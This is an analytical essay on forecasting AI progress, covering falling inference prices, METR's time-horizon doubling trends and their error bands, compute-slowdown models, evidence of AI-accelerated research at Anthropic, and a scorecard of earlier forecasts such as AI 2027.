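The choice of functional unit probably explains much of the disagreement. Epoch AI used the price per token, the fragment of text that models read and write and companies charge for. Gundlach and his co-authors used the price of running a whole benchmark. Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer than older models. If the price per token falls to a tenth but an answer takes five times as many tokens, the price of the answer falls only by half. The price of completing the task is therefore the better unit for a customer who needs an answer.

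The starting point also matters, because the first model to reach a new level is usually an expensive flagship that cheaper models soon match. A series that starts with the flagship and stops a year or two later will contain little besides this steep early drop in price. Developers may also train small models on material close to a well-known test, and a cheap model can then match the old model's score without being as useful.

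Even the slower estimate, a factor of 5 to 10 a year, is faster than any rate in Farmer and Lafond's data. It means the price falls by 80% to 90% a year, halving every four to five months. The fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, fell by 57% a year, and the median technology by about 7%. The AI price series also cover only about three years, less than half the length of the shortest series in that collection. They measure the right kind of quantity, but they are too short to show how often such a trend breaks.

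## How far can AI trends be extrapolated on this evidence?

The time horizon series starts in 2019, earlier than the price series. Seven years of data are enough to estimate the slope, but not how often it changes. A forecaster can partly make up for this with evidence from other technologies, by assuming that the time horizon deviates from its trend about as much as the cost of a very rapidly improving technology would.

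### A two-year forecast with borrowed error bands

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published forecast. METR puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196.5 days, or a drift of 1.29 a year. At that rate, the time horizon grows 3.6-fold in one year and 13-fold in two.

The width of the error band depends on the volatility. The time horizon series has too few models in its early years to measure this directly, but Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and volatility offers a substitute. Their straight line gives a volatility of 1.00 when the speed of improvement is 1.29. A second line, which is straight on logarithmic scales, gives 0.61:

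K = e^(−0.68) · (−μ)^0.72

With seven yearly changes of data and a forecast two years ahead, their error formula multiplies the volatility by 1.91.

| Volatility | One standard deviation | Growth in two years, one-standard-deviation range | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | factor of 3.2 | 4-fold to 42-fold | 0.9 |
| 1.00 | factor of 6.8 | 2-fold to 89-fold | 1.5 |

No technology in Farmer and Lafond's data improved this fast. The fastest, DNA sequencing, has a drift of 0.84 in absolute value, so both lines extend well beyond the data they were fitted to. The wider band, from the straight line, seems safer because that line explains more of the variation between technologies (87% against 73%). DNA sequencing was also more volatile than either line predicts (0.83, against 0.66 for the straight line and 0.45 for the other), though that is a single series with 12 yearly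 changes.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. That is a standard deviation of about 0.66 on the logarithmic scale, as large as one year's volatility in the narrower version. With both sources of error included, the central forecast for February 2028 is 158 hours, or four working weeks, and the narrower band runs from about one working week to 15. According to second-hand reports from November 2026, the best models can already do tasks that take a person a working week. If those reports are right, models reached the lower end of the range 15 months early.

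### How an extrapolation from February 2025 fared

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR puts its time horizon at 60 minutes on the newer tasks. That March, METR published its original doubling time of 207 days. The next table extends the 60 minutes at that rate and compares the forecast with later leading models.

| Model | Released | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate | Estimate divided by prediction |
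|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 minutes | 121 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 minutes | 214 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 191 minutes | about 720 minutes | 3.8 |

The extrapolation was too low every time. For a one-year forecast from six years of data, the error formula gives a standard deviation of 0.63 with the lower volatility and 1.01 with the higher one. The error for Opus 4.6 is 1.33 (the natural logarithm of 3.8), which is 2.1 standard deviations with the lower volatility and 1.3 with the higher. A result at least this far above the forecast should occur about 2% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second.

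The comparison isn't exact, because the doubling time comes from the old task set and the horizons from the new one. The choice of tasks matters for some models. On the old tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, only 1.4 times the prediction, while Opus 4.5's was still 2.1 times the prediction. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes METR's downward correction of March 2026, but the other figures predate it, so growth probably looks slightly slower than it was.

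Measurement error could explain more of the gap. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and the one for Opus 4.6 is much wider. If the two errors are treated as independent, adding them to the lower-volatility band reduces the gap to 1.4 standard deviations. A single result of that size is no reason to reject the error model. The slope of the trend line is harder to defend because four leading models in a row were above the line, although their results are not independent, since they share tasks and a starting point.

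The forecaster could have used a faster trend at the time. As Ho and colleagues point out, METR also noted in its original paper that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. Extending the 60-minute time horizon at that pace gives 7.2 hours for February 2026, which is 40% below the estimate for Opus 4.6 but well inside that estimate's interval.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their own capability scale. They fitted a line to the scores of leading models up to September 2024 and extended it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They chose that cutoff as the worst case for the method, because reasoning models appeared that month.

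### Which slope to extend

The past two years therefore support using the recent, faster slope. The historical databases support using the long-run slope, because Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data. The further ahead the forecast, the more the two slopes' predictions differ.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 4 years |
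|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold | 170-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold | 2,300-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 300-fold | 92,000-fold |

After one year, the fastest and slowest forecasts in the table differ by a factor of 5, which is no more than the uncertainty in the latest measurement. The factor grows to 23 after two years and to over 500 after four. By four years, the range is too wide to be useful for planning.

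*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, makes the same point about errors in the level and the slope. If all horizons are really half as long as measured, every future milestone arrives one doubling time later. If the doubling time is wrong, the error in the date grows with the number of doublings left before the milestone. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is 3.8 doublings away. It would arrive in January 2027 on the fast trend and in February 2028 on the slow one. A horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would arrive in late 2027 on the fast trend and in early 2030 on the slow one.

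The paper's own extrapolation started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days. It projected a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. The paper warned that limits on computing power could slow the trend and that AI help with research could speed it up.

A speedup or slowdown in the trend would be hard to see at first. Suppose the doubling time is now four months. If it stays constant, ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 26 months, and if each takes 10% longer, they take 64. The first three doublings, however, take 12, 11 and 13 months respectively. A difference of a month is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon, so the three curves would look the same for the first year.

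METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set. The data from the most recent models are therefore the least precise, although they would help most in choosing between the curves.

### If computing power grows more slowly

A forecaster who can't read a slowdown from the curve can look at what feeds it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the time horizon to computing power with two equations:

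Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used for training. A is the quality of the algorithms, measured so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how A improves. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

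If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Better algorithms therefore also depend on computing power, through experiments. If C and E grow at the same rate, the result is

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where all growth rates are logarithmic and ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The researchers estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Because they take the multiplier to be constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

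They then used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the slower pace continues. On these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

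The same rule gives a rough estimate of the effect of the spending limits discussed earlier. The next table assumes that total research compute grows at the same rate as training compute, and that the current growth of 5.2-fold a year corresponds to a doubling time of either seven or four months.

| What happens to compute | Yearly growth | Doubling time, if now 7 months | Doubling time, if now 4 months |
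|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend continues | 5.2-fold | 7 months | 4 months |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.7-fold | 9 months | 5 months |
| Spending grows 29% a year, like the largest companies' cash flow | 1.9-fold | 18 months | 10 months |
| Spending grows only as fast as the economy | 1.5-fold | 27 months | 16 months |

Even in the last row, the time horizon keeps growing exponentially, but extending the four-month doubling for three years after such a slowdown would overestimate it by a factor of about 100.

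It is unclear how far to trust the rule, because compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025. The data are consistent with compute driving the horizon, but also with both simply rising over time. Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart for the same reason.

To get around this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. They gave each family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope then explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. This supports a steady effect of training compute, though they call the evidence limited, and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The comparison doesn't test the second equation,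 in which experiments drive better algorithms.

The points also level off slightly at the top. If extra compute does bring diminishing returns, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

Events since publication are evidence against strict proportionality between horizon growth and compute growth. In its study of Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent acceleration. If horizon growth can speed up without faster compute growth, it could also slow by less than compute growth does. The projected dates may also be out of date. If models can now do week-long tasks and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown starts.

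### If AI speeds up its own development

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI systems do so much of the research that progress no longer depends on more computing power. The best evidence on how close this is comes from METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the overall estimate that in October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with wide uncertainty. These figures imply that without AI, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

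METR argues that AI is the main cause of the acceleration, partly by ruling out other causes. METR thinks a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

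In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and that a gain for individuals is not the same as a gain for the company. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

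The acceleration has not yet shown up clearly in the time horizon. If the horizon's growth had sped up by the same factor as Anthropic's index, its doubling time would have dropped from 89 days to 47, but the latest reported figure is about 110 days. Both results could still be right, because Anthropic is only one company, the index and the horizon measure different things, and Anthropic had not released the models with the highest scores.

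Naam offers two other explanations. Much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the rest. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. METR acknowledges that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look more impressive.

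A one-time doubling of the pace is a trend break, after which the new slope might hold for years. A feedback loop would be different, because each improvement would speed up the next one. Whether that happens depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour L to their second equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · (E^(1−α) · L^α)^λ

The cited estimates for OpenAI are 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β. Suppose AI systems replace the human researchers, so that L rises in proportion to A, while compute stays fixed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αλ−β), which rises over time only if α times λ/β is greater than 1. With these estimates the product is 0.64, so each round of improvement would be slower than the last unless compute also grew.

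This is weak reassurance, because the estimates come from one company in a period when humans did the research, and better algorithms might make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. If L rose as A to the power of 1.6 or more, the growth rate would increase. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

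Some of the recent rapid progress could also be temporary. Developers have been devoting a growing share of compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. If that share rises from 2% to 40% in two years, the annual growth factor for reinforcement learning compute is about 4.5 times that for total compute. Once the share is large, it can't keep growing at this rate, and progress that depended on that growth should slow.

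### From test tasks to real research

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America gives this as a reason for the large gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that the method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. A trend in checkable tasks may therefore continue without extending to research as a whole.

In Naam's analysis of data from Google's and OpenAI's own use of AI, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from capability indices are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

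Some gap is unsurprising because METR times people who are new to a project, and specialists who know it may finish the same task up to ten times faster. METR also expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasting than its size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons for real research also doubled every four months, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. If they grow more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay gets longer every year. His argument relies on a short data series, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November releases.

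### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Developers could also slow down by choice. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown by all leading AI companies after several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. His call is weak evidence that the trend will slow, because competing companies have reasons to carry on and METR found Anthropic improving its models faster than ever in October.

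If all progress stops for six months and then resumes at the old rate, every later milestone arrives six months late. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon on any date after the pause would be about 35% of what the old trend implied. A lasting limit on the size of training runs would lower the growth rate, so the time horizon would fall further and further below the old trend.

METR mostly publishes horizons for public models, so if a company keeps training but delays its releases, the public trend slows even though capability growth doesn't. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included.

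### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters expected very different things of AI in 2025 and 2026. The table includes *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues, early 2026 | ceiling of about 3.5 hours | about 12 hours in February 2026 |
| 207-day doubling from February 2025 | 3.2 hours in February 2026 | about 12 hours |
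| Four-month doubling from February 2025 | 7.2 hours in February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| *AI 2027*, accelerating growth | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | about 4 hours in early 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for 2026 | AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 | about 2 at Anthropic (range 1.3 to 3) |

The accelerating curve came closest, although it seemed to fail at first. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, because no model was likely to have a horizon eight times as long by December. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, according to Naam, so the curve's prediction was only a few months early. The reader had good reasons but drew too strong a conclusion from a single model.

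*AI 2027* did worse on two other measures. Another reader of tdo's post noted that the scenario implied a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by the end of August 2025, when the best actual score was about 75%. Naam finds that the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. However, thezvi considers Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule for speeding up research.

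On test tasks, forecasters who expected a slowdown did worst. But the five forecasts are not independent, because four concern the same measure and all cover the same short period, in which progress accelerated. Not long before, extrapolation had failed in the opposite direction. Extending OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute from AlphaGo Zero would have overestimated the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020 by a factor of more than 250. A forecaster who concluded from this that fast AI trends soon slow down would then have underestimated the time horizon.

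Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, have no track record yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that without resolved forecasts, nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time. They also find that estimated arrival dates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one large survey of experts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year, to 2047.

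Such revisions suggest that progress surprised the experts, but not that the new dates are right. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier again next year should already have moved them. The surveys, markets and models also share much of their evidence. If most forecasters responded to the same benchmark results, and those results overstate progress on real work, all three methods could be wrong in the same direction.
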